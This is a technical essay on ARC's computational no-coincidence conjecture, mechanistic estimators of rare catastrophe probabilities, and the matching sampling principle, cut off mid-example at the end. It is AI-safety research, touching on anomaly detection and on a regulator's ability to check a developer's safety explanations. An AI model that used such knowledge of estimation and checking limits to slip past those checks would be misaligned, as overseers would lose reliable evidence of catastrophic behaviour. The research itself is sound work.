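# If the No-Coincidence Conjecture Is False: What Would Happen to Worst-Case Safety Estimates for Neural Networks

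## The conjecture and the estimators built on it

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unproved statement about circuits, the arrangements of logic gates that computer scientists use as a simple model of computation. Roughly, the conjecture is that whenever a circuit has a property far too improbable to be an accident, a short description of the circuit's structure can account for that property. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). ARC studies circuits because it hopes to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic by analysing the network's internals, and this plan works only if such an analysis exists.

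Testing alone cannot supply such an estimate when the catastrophe is rare. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and one request in 100 million leads to a catastrophic output, which makes about one catastrophe a day. A developer who tries the model on a million requests of the same kind has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer can then conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 300 times the true rate. Ten times as many clean tests would lower that bound only tenfold. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an extreme case in which telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 by sampling would take about 2^256 samples.

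The developer wants to know the catastrophe probability, the chance that the model's output is catastrophic on an input drawn from a stated distribution. This probability can be too small to show up in tests and still matter a great deal, because deployment involves far more inputs than testing.

### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

Let p(M) be the catastrophe probability of a network M, and G(M) an algorithm's estimate of it. Under a worst-case guarantee, |G(M) − p(M)| ≤ ε for every network M in some class, including one that an adversary picked after reading the algorithm's code. For rare catastrophes, ε has to be small compared with the probabilities that matter, since otherwise an algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. An average-case guarantee bounds only the average error over a stated probability distribution of networks, so estimates for particular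 networks can be very bad if those networks are rare enough.

An estimate can be right on average over a family of logical formulas and far off on particular members. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers families of formulas with k clauses, where each clause holds if at least one of three conditions on the input bits holds, and the members of a family differ only in which bits they negate. Over random negations a clause holds 7/8 of the time, so the average formula in the family accepts a fraction (7/8)^k of inputs, which is 34% for eight clauses. Suppose all eight clauses concern the same three bits. A formula that uses each of the eight possible patterns of negation once rejects every input, while a formula that repeats one clause eight times accepts 7/8 of inputs. The 34% estimate is exactly right on average over the family, but it is 34 percentage points too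 high for the first formula and 53 too low for the second, so an adversary could submit the second to hide a high acceptance rate.

Estimates of this kind can improve a lot without becoming worst-case estimates. Neyman refined the family average by accounting for how each variable's negations are distributed. On ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, the refined estimate explained 78% of the variation in the true acceptance rates. This is useful for a typical formula but gives no guarantee for a specific formula that someone chooses. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an even weaker requirement, which they call accuracy. In its simplest form, it requires only that the errors average to zero over a distribution, so overestimates may cancel underestimates.

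### Estimating from structure

Neyman separates inductive estimates from deductive ones. An inductive estimate comes from running a circuit on some inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. A deductive estimate comes from the circuit's structure. A mechanistic estimator is an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour deductively and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. This is appealing for rare catastrophes because a structural argument can estimate a probability as small as 2^-256 without waiting for the event to happen.

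Deduction of this kind soon reaches two quantities whose relation nobody has worked out. A proof could not continue from there, but a mechanistic estimator still has to return a number, so it needs a default assumption. Christiano and colleagues propose the presumption of independence. If an estimator has probabilities for events A and B and no information on how they are related, it multiplies them to estimate the probability that both occur. It revises that estimate when an argument shows a connection.

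A circuit with three input bits is enough to show the rule at work. Let each bit be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the circuit compute

(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3).

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so each of the two inner gates outputs 1 with probability 1/4. An estimator that assumes independence multiplies these probabilities and returns 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is wrong because x2 feeds both inner gates. Once someone points this out, the estimate is easy to correct. If the left-hand gate outputs 1, then x2 is already 1, so the right-hand gate outputs 1 whenever x3 is 1, which has probability 1/2. The product becomes 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

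The remark that x2 feeds both gates is an explanation in the sense that matters here. An explanation, or advice string, is a string π that describes a network's structure to an algorithm. Humans need not be able to read it. In this case it is a few words long, anyone can check it against the circuit, and it removes the whole error. (A shared input does not always push the estimate down. Christiano and colleagues work through a different small circuit in which the naive estimate is 30/64 and the truth is 2/8.)

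An estimate can be revised this way many times. Christiano and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the estimator treats the values 0 to 9 as equally likely for each digit, so each digit contributes 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After a proof for each of the twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is exact. At every stage the estimator returns a definite best guess, whose quality depends on the arguments it has received.

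The only pair of consecutive primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A heuristic argument that misses this connection predicts infinitely many pairs. An integer near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, we would expect about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, and hence infinitely many in all, with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in a heuristic argument measure the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that somebody has missed a connection. A catastrophe probability of one in a trillion from a mechanistic estimator would have the same limitation, so it would be useful only if the advice contained the relevant connections.

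Designing a general estimator is an open problem in its own right, and nobody has yet built one that behaves as it should. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties they wanted, including the presumption of independence and respect for proofs (an estimate must not contradict a proof supplied to the estimator), and knew of no estimator with all six. Neyman later gave a fast algorithm that respects proofs and whose estimates add up correctly when one splits a circuit into cases. He then proved that no fast algorithm can do both and keep every estimated probability between 0 and 1, unless P = PP, an equality between two classes of computational problem that very few theorists believe in. ARC nevertheless works from the hypothesis, which it calls the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same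 computing time. Every estimator design needs suitable advice to exist, and the no-coincidence conjecture is about whether it does.

### Gowers's principle

The idea behind the conjecture comes from pure mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks what justifies mathematicians' confidence in claims they cannot prove. One of his examples is the belief that every sequence of digits appears in the decimal expansion of π as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. Gowers believes the claim anyway because he thinks any bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits.

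His no-coincidence principle generalises the first half of that argument: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A favourite test case is the number e^(π√163), which is about 262537412640768743.99999999999925. The reason for the twelve 9s after the decimal point comes from number theory and isn't apparent from the digits. The number can be expanded as a series whose first terms are the integers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny, so the total is very close to an integer.

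Gowers restricts the principle to statements that are sufficiently natural, and he spends much of the paper on what "natural" could mean. This makes the principle hard to apply to a neural network or a large circuit, since neither is a natural mathematical object. In an online discussion of the conjecture, Jacob Hilton of ARC explained that ARC hopes to use the complexity of a statement in place of mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and ARC does not claim that those ten have reasons. A coincidence calls for a reason when it is much less likely than one would expect to find by checking every possibility.

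### The statement of the conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed several attempts to find a precise version, and the failed ones explain some odd features of the final version. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. A checker can handle those without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also compute a constant function, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. ARC then tried circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output the all-zeros string. Sampling can fail there because the all-zeros output may be too rare to find. But random circuits still did not behave like random functions, so the odds of a circuit having this property by chance remained unclear. Reversible circuits seem to solve this problem too.

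In a reversible circuit every gate sends distinct inputs to distinct outputs, so the circuit as a whole shuffles the 2^(3n) strings of 3n bits without merging any two of them. For such a circuit C, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

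- for every C with property P(C), some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Either condition alone would be trivial to satisfy, since V could accept everything or reject everything. Together they require V to distinguish circuits that have a reason for P from typical circuits, which have none. For example, the circuit that flips all 3n bits has a simple reason. It maps any input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n ones, so P holds, and π can be the observation that C applies one NOT gate to each bit.

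V is therefore something like a proof checker with a lower standard. It accepts when π gives good reason to think that P(C) may be true, so it will sometimes accept when P(C) is false. The Alignment Research Center uses an example to show that this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits have no influence on the end of the output, so only 2^n different cases matter, and each produces n final zeros with probability 2^-n. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this form will therefore satisfy P by chance, and V has to accept them. But the only structure π can describe is that the first n bits are left alone, which is equally true of the circuits of this form that violate P, so V will accept some of those too. This is why the conjecture allows V to accept up to 1% of random circuits. The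 exact figure may not matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a later post, argues that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture, with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger forms of itself.

### The odds against P(C)

P(C) is supposed to be an outrageous coincidence, and one can work out how outrageous. Computer scientists conjecture that a random reversible circuit of modest depth is, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from a random shuffling of all the strings, so treat it as one. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits free, which gives 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a chance of about 2^-n of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. On average, then, 2^n inputs violate P, and P requires that none do. Treating the inputs as independent, the probability of this is

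(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The last step uses the fact that (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e for large m. Here m = 2^n, and the expression is (1 − 1/m)^m raised to the power 2^n.

At n = 20 the circuit acts on 60 bits, and a typical circuit has about a million violations. The chance of having none is about 10^-455,000, but some circuits could still satisfy P by luck if there were enough of them. The Alignment Research Center suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each, where every gate is one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. A layer can be built in at most (3n)! × (8!)^n ways, where (3n)! accounts for the ways to assign wires to gates. For n = 20 and 400 layers, this gives at most about 10^69,600 circuits. Multiplying this by the chance of having no violations gives an expected number of circuits that satisfy P by luck below 10^-385,000, so there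 should be none.

Some circuits do satisfy P. One that flips every bit fits ARC's format, with a first layer of NOTs and 399 layers that do nothing. One circuit in 10^69,600 is a tiny fraction, but it is more than 10^385,000 times the fraction expected by chance. In this sense, satisfying P requires a reason other than chance.

Smaller circuits could satisfy P by luck. At n = 10 the chance is about 10^-445, but there are up to 10^7,800 circuits of ARC's form, so many of them could be lucky. By this count, the expected number of lucky circuits falls below one at around n = 17. These small cases don't refute the conjecture, because it concerns scaling as n grows and because a verifier can check small circuits by brute force. At n = 10 there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros, and the circuit has about a thousand gates, so checking every input takes about a billion steps, the cube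 of the circuit's size. In general, a circuit needs close to 2^n gates before it could plausibly satisfy P by luck, and at that size V can check all 2^(2n) relevant inputs in time polynomial in the circuit's size, without needing an explanation.

None of this proves that large lucky circuits do not exist. The calculation relies on the presumption of independence, and ARC expects that nobody could rule out a single circuit that satisfies P by chance, so it thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics. There is a little experimental evidence for the conjecture. In the online discussion, Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reported that small reversible circuits the group had generated to satisfy P had such obvious structure that one look was enough to see why P held. This is weak support, because a small circuit has little room for structure that would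 obscure why it satisfies P. The circuits that would threaten the conjecture are large ones that satisfy P because of some structure that no short string can convey.

### Why ARC cares

A trained neural network also predicts its training data so well that the same performance from a network with random weights would be astonishing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain that performance in full. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, usually look for explanations of particular components that a person can follow. ARC does not think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures relevant to safety, so it wants explanations that algorithms can use. It wants to use them for estimating rare catastrophic behaviour and for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a network arrives at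 an ordinary-looking output by an unusual internal route.

ARC expects such explanations to exist because it thinks all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation, in Gowers's sense, and a trained network is an example of such structure. Other researchers were divided when ARC put this to them, and they had little to argue about because the principle was informal. The conjecture is meant to be precise enough that it could be wrong. In a preface to the Alignment Forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC dates the conjecture to 2023, describes its belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the overall agenda, and says it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time.

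Reversible circuits are a loose analogy for neural networks. P(C) is an all-or-nothing property of a scrambled permutation, whereas low training loss is a matter of degree in a system that an optimiser adjusted step by step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the circuit conjecture as a test of the general intuition and does not derive anything about networks from it. If the conjecture is false, ARC writes, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and decide "to pivot to a new research direction", provided the failure is not an artefact of a badly drafted statement. ARC thinks the conjecture could be false for such an uninteresting reason, but considers it more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason.

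## What a refutation would prove, and which safety claims it would reach

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time verifier V, with any polynomial limit on the length of its advice, either misses some circuit that satisfies P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Each V must fail at infinitely many values of n. If V failed only up to n = 50, one could in theory repair it by having it check every relevant input whenever n is 50 or less. There could be up to 2^100 inputs, more than any computer could check, but 2^100 is a fixed number, so the repaired V would still run in polynomial time.

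A single strange circuit therefore doesn't refute the conjecture. Suppose a team finds a circuit with n = 1,000 that satisfies P for no reason anyone can discover. V can be hard-coded to accept that circuit, and the same method works for any finite list of such circuits.

An infinite family of circuits is not enough to refute the conjecture either, if one fast program generates it. Suppose the program turns a random seed into a circuit that satisfies P, perhaps by a method (such as cryptographic obfuscation) that hides why P holds. The advice can be the seed, and V can rerun the program and compare the result with the circuit it received. The definition permits this because it allows the advice to contain secrets. One participant in the online discussion of the conjecture argued that nobody could ever prove a counterexample, because a proof that some family satisfies P could itself serve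 as the advice. The reply was that a refutation need not exhibit a family, since it could show that every V misses some circuit without identifying one.

### NP and coNP

A refutation of this kind would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit violates P is an NP question, since an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros can serve as the certificate. Whether a circuit satisfies P is therefore a coNP question.

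The Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows that deciding whether a circuit satisfies P is as hard as any question in coNP. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary circuit D, from n bits to one bit, ever outputs 1. We can build a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing when D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros when D(x) = 1, which violates P, and becomes all ones when D(x) = 0. So C′ satisfies P exactly when D never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post reverses this last condition, but the argument still works once it is corrected.) Certifying that a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard example of a hardest question in coNP.

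Suppose NP = coNP. Then every circuit satisfying P has a short certificate proving it, and a fast V exists that accepts exactly the circuits satisfying P. This V meets the first condition because it accepts all of them, and it meets the second as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits satisfy P.

There is good reason to think they are that rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, rely on a theorem by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent. It would be enough for pairs of outputs to be sufficiently close to independent. The number of violations would then have a mean and variance of about 2^n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of no violations would be at most about 2^-n, which is one in a million at n = 20. This bound is much weaker than the e^(−2^n)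 that full independence would give, but it is still far below 1%.

If random circuits rarely satisfy the property P, then NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, so a proof that the conjecture is false would also prove that NP ≠ coNP. As de Bona points out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, this would imply that P ≠ NP (here P is the class of questions that a fast algorithm can answer, not the property P). Such a proof is therefore unlikely to come soon.

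Most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe that NP ≠ coNP, but this would not imply that the conjecture is false. If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. But V may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, so it can use crude tests. For example, V could count the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions look unusual. It would be wrong about many of those circuits, but they are rare enough among random circuits to stay within the 1%.

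Evidence against the conjecture will therefore probably be conditional or indirect. A conditional refutation would start from an unproved hardness assumption that implies NP ≠ coNP, and the usual assumptions are not known to imply this. For example, the existence of one-way functions, which most of cryptography relies on, implies P ≠ NP but is not known to imply NP ≠ coNP. The usual assumptions are about an attacker who works without help, but V receives the most helpful advice possible for each circuit, so a conditional refutation would need a problem that stays hard even with such advice.

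Indirect evidence could come from ARC's own attempts to find explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs advice about structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag". ARC did prove an analogue of the conjecture for counting triangles in random graphs before it turned to circuits. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but ARC concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and I give the result little weight for the same reason.

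### False for the wrong reason

A proof that the conjecture is false might show little about explanations, because the fault could lie in how the conjecture is worded. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that it may have "messed up the conjecture statement" in a way it has not anticipated. The statement already has one harmless flaw, at n = 1. In ARC's distribution, a random circuit of that size is a single gate, chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 ways to shuffle the eight strings of three bits. Property P holds when the four strings ending in 0 all go to strings ending in 1, which happens for 4! × 4! = 576 gates. V has to accept all of these, but they make up 1.4% of the total, and V is allowed to accept at most 1% of random circuits. Reading the conjecture as a claim about large n removes the problem.

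Other accidents would be harder to shrug off but still beside the point. If random circuits of every size turned out to satisfy P more than 1% of the time, no V could meet both conditions. ARC would then drop the conjecture on the ground that P had never been an outrageous coincidence. Or explanations might always exist but sometimes be slightly longer than any polynomial. That would refute the conjecture, yet a length that outgrows every polynomial in the limit can be modest at the size of a real network. Equally, advice whose length is the sixth power of the circuit's size is polynomial and quite useless for a circuit with a trillion gates. (ARC in fact expects advice only slightly longer than the circuit to be enough.)

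The formal statement can also be true without showing that explanations exist. ARC notes that a verifier might meet both conditions using advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure.

### The 99% threshold

De Bona's result is relevant to whether a refutation would depend on the 99% figure, which looks arbitrary. He works with a slightly weaker conjecture, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that violate P, and shows how to build a better verifier from a given one.

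The construction starts with a verifier V0 that meets the weaker conjecture. A circuit is a false accept if it violates P but some advice makes V0 accept it. Deciding whether C is a false accept is an NP problem, because an input that shows the violation and the advice that V0 accepts together form a short certificate. Deciding whether a circuit violates P is as hard as any NP problem, so there is a fast translation f from circuits to circuits such that f(C) violates P exactly when C is a false accept. The new verifier, V1, accepts C only if V0 accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

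If C satisfies P, it is not a false accept, so f(C) also satisfies P and V1 accepts C, as it should. If C is a false accept, then f(C) violates P. V0 rejects 99% of random circuits that violate P, so one might hope that it rejects f(C) too, in which case V1 avoids the error.

This hope needs an assumption, because f might turn every false accept into another false accept. De Bona assumes that one can always find a translation for which at least a fixed fraction δ of false accepts don't become false accepts again, and calls this Reduction-Regularity. In support, he suggests that f could pass through a different hard problem, which would probably remove the structure that led V0 to accept wrongly. Under this assumption, the error rate after m rounds is at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to bring this bound below one in a million.

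Each round can raise the bound on V's running time to some power γ, so 88 rounds with γ = 2 would multiply the exponent by 2^88. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate.

The contrapositive of the result makes the 99% version easier to refute. If Reduction-Regularity holds, a sceptic can refute it by showing that every fast verifier that accepts all circuits satisfying P also accepts more than, say, one in a trillion of the random circuits that violate P. Refuting the 99% version would not by itself refute a 90% version, but it would under a similar assumption starting at 90%.

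De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. The verifier's growing running time blocks the argument that endless amplification would remove all errors and so give NP = coNP. The replies under *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* are mainly about how fast that running time grows. At n = 20 there are at most about 10^69,600 circuits of ARC's form, so a verifier with an error rate below 10^-69,600 would make no errors. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of digits in that figure, such a verifier would be fast enough to make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. If it grows exponentially in one over the error rate, that equivalence does not follow. Hilton found the version with exponential growth plausible and said it would not much reduce his confidence in the principle. He also did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true.

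### A version for neural networks

A refutation for reversible circuits would leave open whether anything similar happens in neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson look for random networks analogous to random circuits, meaning networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They find that whether a random network has this property depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input.

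Let k be the correlation between the values that two inputs produce at one layer of a wide random network. With suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is a polynomial or power series in k, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. Its constant term is the square of the activation function's average value divided by the average of its square, where both averages are over a standard Gaussian. If the average value is zero, as it is for tanh, the constant term is zero and correlations shrink exponentially with depth. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant term is 1/π. Two unrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation tends to 1 with depth. Deep random ReLU networks thus treat all inputs nearly alike, much as the random Boolean circuits that ARC had to abandon mostly compute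 constants. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU prevents this by making its average value zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The two conditions on V are the same as before.

As written, this seems to be false for an uninteresting reason. Each output coordinate is negative with probability 1/2, so a given input produces an all-negative output with probability 2^-n. There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number of violations is 1, compared with 2^n for ARC's circuits. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance of no violations is about 1/e, or 37%. V would have to accept all of those networks, so it could not reject 99% of random ones. The paper does not raise this objection.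 Restricting the property to the first n/2 output coordinates would fix the problem, because the expected number of violations would then be 2^(n/2), and having none would again look outrageous.

The repaired version would still have weaker support than the original. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem uses an approximation for wide networks and shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width. The chance of having no violations should be far smaller than that, so the theorem cannot confirm that the property is as rare as it looks. By contrast, the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

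They are agnostic about their conjecture. On ARC's version, they write that its failure would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common", and that we should then expect such circuits inside AI models. This is a stronger conclusion than a refutation would support. The conjecture fails if each verifier misses one circuit at infinitely many sizes, and such circuits could be vanishingly rare even among the rare circuits that satisfy P. A refutation would show that inscrutable circuits exist, but not that they are common or that training would ever produce one.

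### The matching sampling principle

ARC's current plan for estimating catastrophes rests on the matching sampling principle (MSP), which Neyman sets out in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Let M_θ(x) be 1 if a network with parameters θ behaves catastrophically on input x and 0 if it does not, so that the average E_x[M_θ(x)] is the catastrophe probability. A first attempt at the MSP is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0

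(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)],

with a running time of O(Time(M_θ)/ε²). That is the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, and the right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many random samples.

Matching sampling in this sense is not enough to estimate a rare catastrophe. Suppose the true probability is 10^-8 and sampling uses a million runs, so ε² = 10^-6. The bound on the squared error is then 10^-14, which allows an error of 10^-7, ten times the true probability. An estimator that always returned zero would pass, as it would whenever the expected number of catastrophes among the samples is below about one. ARC treats the MSP as a minimum requirement and hopes that a mechanistic estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they are highly structured. The safety case depends on this hope,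 which is not part of the MSP.

The first attempt also has a hole in it, since π can just state the answer. ARC's remedy is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The context might be the instructions that a business gives its chatbot, for instance, and x the customer's message. G must now estimate a separate average for each context, and with enough contexts π is too short to list them all. In the mainline MSP, every θ has a short π such that for every ε

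E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

This claim is worst-case over θ but average-case over c. ARC does not require accuracy for every context c, because c could encode an arbitrary program that π contains no information about.

The mainline version guarantees that a good π exists but not that anyone can find it. Train-and-explain addresses this. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters T(s). For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E, with a running time at most a constant factor longer, that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), such that

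E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

The E with subscripts is an average, and E(s) is the explanation. The mainline MSP is the special case where T and E both have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst θ and E can pick the best π.

There is also an average-case form, with no advice at all. For parameters drawn at random from a stated distribution,

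E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])²] ≤ ε² E_θ[Var_x[M_θ(x)]].

This is the form ARC has results for. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple random networks, and concludes that estimating the outputs of networks produced by training, or chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the process that produced those networks.

An example from ARC shows how advice is supposed to work. A circuit has 100 input bits, and a naive calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling about 10,000 inputs would detect the difference. Suppose the difference arises because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice is then that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G runs the circuit on the 1,024 cases. The advice does not include the 49%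 figure, which is an accident with no explanation.

### Advice that nobody can check

A network with no short explanation need not break the mainline MSP, even though G would have no such explanation to use. To see why, take a reversible circuit C that satisfies P, and let M_C(x) be 1 if x violates P and 0 otherwise. The output is always zero, so its variance is zero, and the MSP requires an error of exactly zero at every ε. A sampler meets this requirement because every output it samples is zero. A mechanistic estimator cannot extrapolate from samples in this way, so for a circuit with no visible structure it starts from an estimate of 2^-n, and checking a hundred inputs and finding that M_C is zero on each barely lowers that estimate.

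But π can supply what is missing with a single bit that marks C as having no violations. G reads the bit and returns zero. Contexts do not prevent this, because the answer is zero in every context. The bound therefore holds for C even if there is no short explanation of why C satisfies P.

The same bit would be false for a random circuit, but G would still return zero. The MSP allows this because it requires only that some π work for each θ, regardless of what a misleading π does. But G cannot serve as the verifier V in the conjecture, because V has to withstand misleading advice on 99% of random circuits. So the mainline MSP could meet its bounds even if the conjecture is false. ARC has not put it this way, but the argument uses only ARC's definitions.

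An estimator that copies an asserted answer may not be mechanistic, but nobody can settle this because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center offers only its rule against extrapolating from seen inputs to unseen ones, and reading a bit from π does not break it.

ARC also decided that G need not be able to check its advice. Its example is a family of networks that behave like random oracles, so each θ gives an unrelated random function. Suppose θ has 1,000 bits, so there are 2^1000 functions, and someone picks the one whose average output is furthest from 1/2. The chance that a given function lies t standard deviations out is roughly e^(−t²/2). Setting this equal to 2^-1000 gives t = √(2 × 1000 × ln 2) ≈ 37, so the chosen function lies about 37 standard deviations from 1/2. Selection alone explains this deviation. The advice can include the deviation, but G has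 no quick way to confirm it.

Suppose each function has a million inputs and the budget is 10,000 runs. The average output of a random function then has a standard deviation of 0.0005, so the chosen function's average differs from 1/2 by about 0.0186. Sampling would have a typical error of 0.005. An estimator given only the information that the function is random would run 10,000 inputs, assume an average of 1/2 for the rest and be wrong by about 0.018, nearly four times the sampling error. Running all million inputs would give the right answer but take a hundred times as many runs.

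In general, an estimator without the unverifiable assertion can match sampling on this family if its time limit is longer by a factor of |θ|, the length of θ. The chosen function's deviation is about √(2|θ| ln 2) divided by 2√N, where N is the number of inputs. If N is greater than about 1.4|θ|/ε², the deviation is small enough for an answer of 1/2 to suffice. If N is smaller, the estimator has time to run every input. ARC says that checkable advice would require this factor of extra time, and does not expect anyone to be able to provide it. For a network with a hundred billion parameters, a million test runs would become at least 10^17.

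A checkable MSP is much closer to the conjecture. Suppose a single estimator of this kind worked for reversible circuits of every size, and that for 99% of random circuits no advice could make it return exactly zero. A verifier could then run the estimator on C with ε = 1 and accept if the answer is zero. This takes polynomial time even with the extra factor of |θ|. The verifier accepts every circuit that satisfies P, given the right advice, because the variance is zero and the answer must be exact. It rejects 99% of random circuits by assumption. The conjecture requires just such a verifier, so if the conjecture is false, no such estimator exists.

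A refutation would do the most damage to safety claims that rely on a checkable explanation. A developer might give a regulator a network and an explanation of why its probability of catastrophe is low. If the regulator could check the explanation against the network, it wouldn't matter who wrote it. If the conjecture is false, we should not expect this kind of check to work for every safe network. The regulator could still use advice it couldn't check, but would then have to trust the developer's account of where the advice came from.

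Train-and-explain relies on this kind of trust. The explaining algorithm has access to the training process, so it can record that training tried many candidates and kept a very unusual one, even if it cannot give a short proof of this to someone who did not observe training. In ARC's view, the guarantee comes from the accuracy of the whole procedure, averaged over the randomness of training, so there is no need to check each explanation. The procedure could still be accurate if the conjecture were false, but one reason to expect this would be gone, because ARC's confidence that there is always some structure to record comes from the no-coincidence principle.

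The table gives the fate of each claim if the conjecture turns out to be false for a reason that does concern explanations.

| Claim | If the conjecture is false | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every circuit satisfying P has short advice that a fast verifier can use, with few false accepts | False | This is the conjecture |
| NP ≠ coNP | True, provided random circuits rarely satisfy P | Stated by de Bona |
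| Gowers's principle for natural mathematical statements | Could still be true, since the offending circuits need not be natural | Inference |
| Trained networks have full explanations | Could still be true, but with less reason to believe it | ARC says it might lose faith in this |
| Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture, once repaired | Undecided, since it concerns different objects | Inference |
| MSP with checkable advice | False, if "checkable" means that no advice makes the estimator return zero on 99% of random circuits | Inference |
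| Mainline MSP | Its bounds can still hold; the "mechanistic" requirement is too vague to test | Inference from ARC's acceptance of uncheckable advice |
| Train-and-explain MSP | Could still be true, especially if training never finds unexplained networks | Inference |
| Average-case MSP | Not directly affected, since it uses no advice and concerns random networks | Inference |

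## How an estimator fails on a network it cannot explain

A mechanistic estimator fills any gap in its explanation with a default value, so its output looks the same whether or not the explanation is complete. Christiano and colleagues contrast such estimators with a proof checker, which can return a question mark when an argument does not settle whether a statement is true.

### One estimate from start to finish

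One of their designs is simple enough to follow all the way through. Take a circuit that adds and multiplies real numbers, with inputs z1 and z2 drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The circuit computes

(z1 + z2) × (1 + z2),

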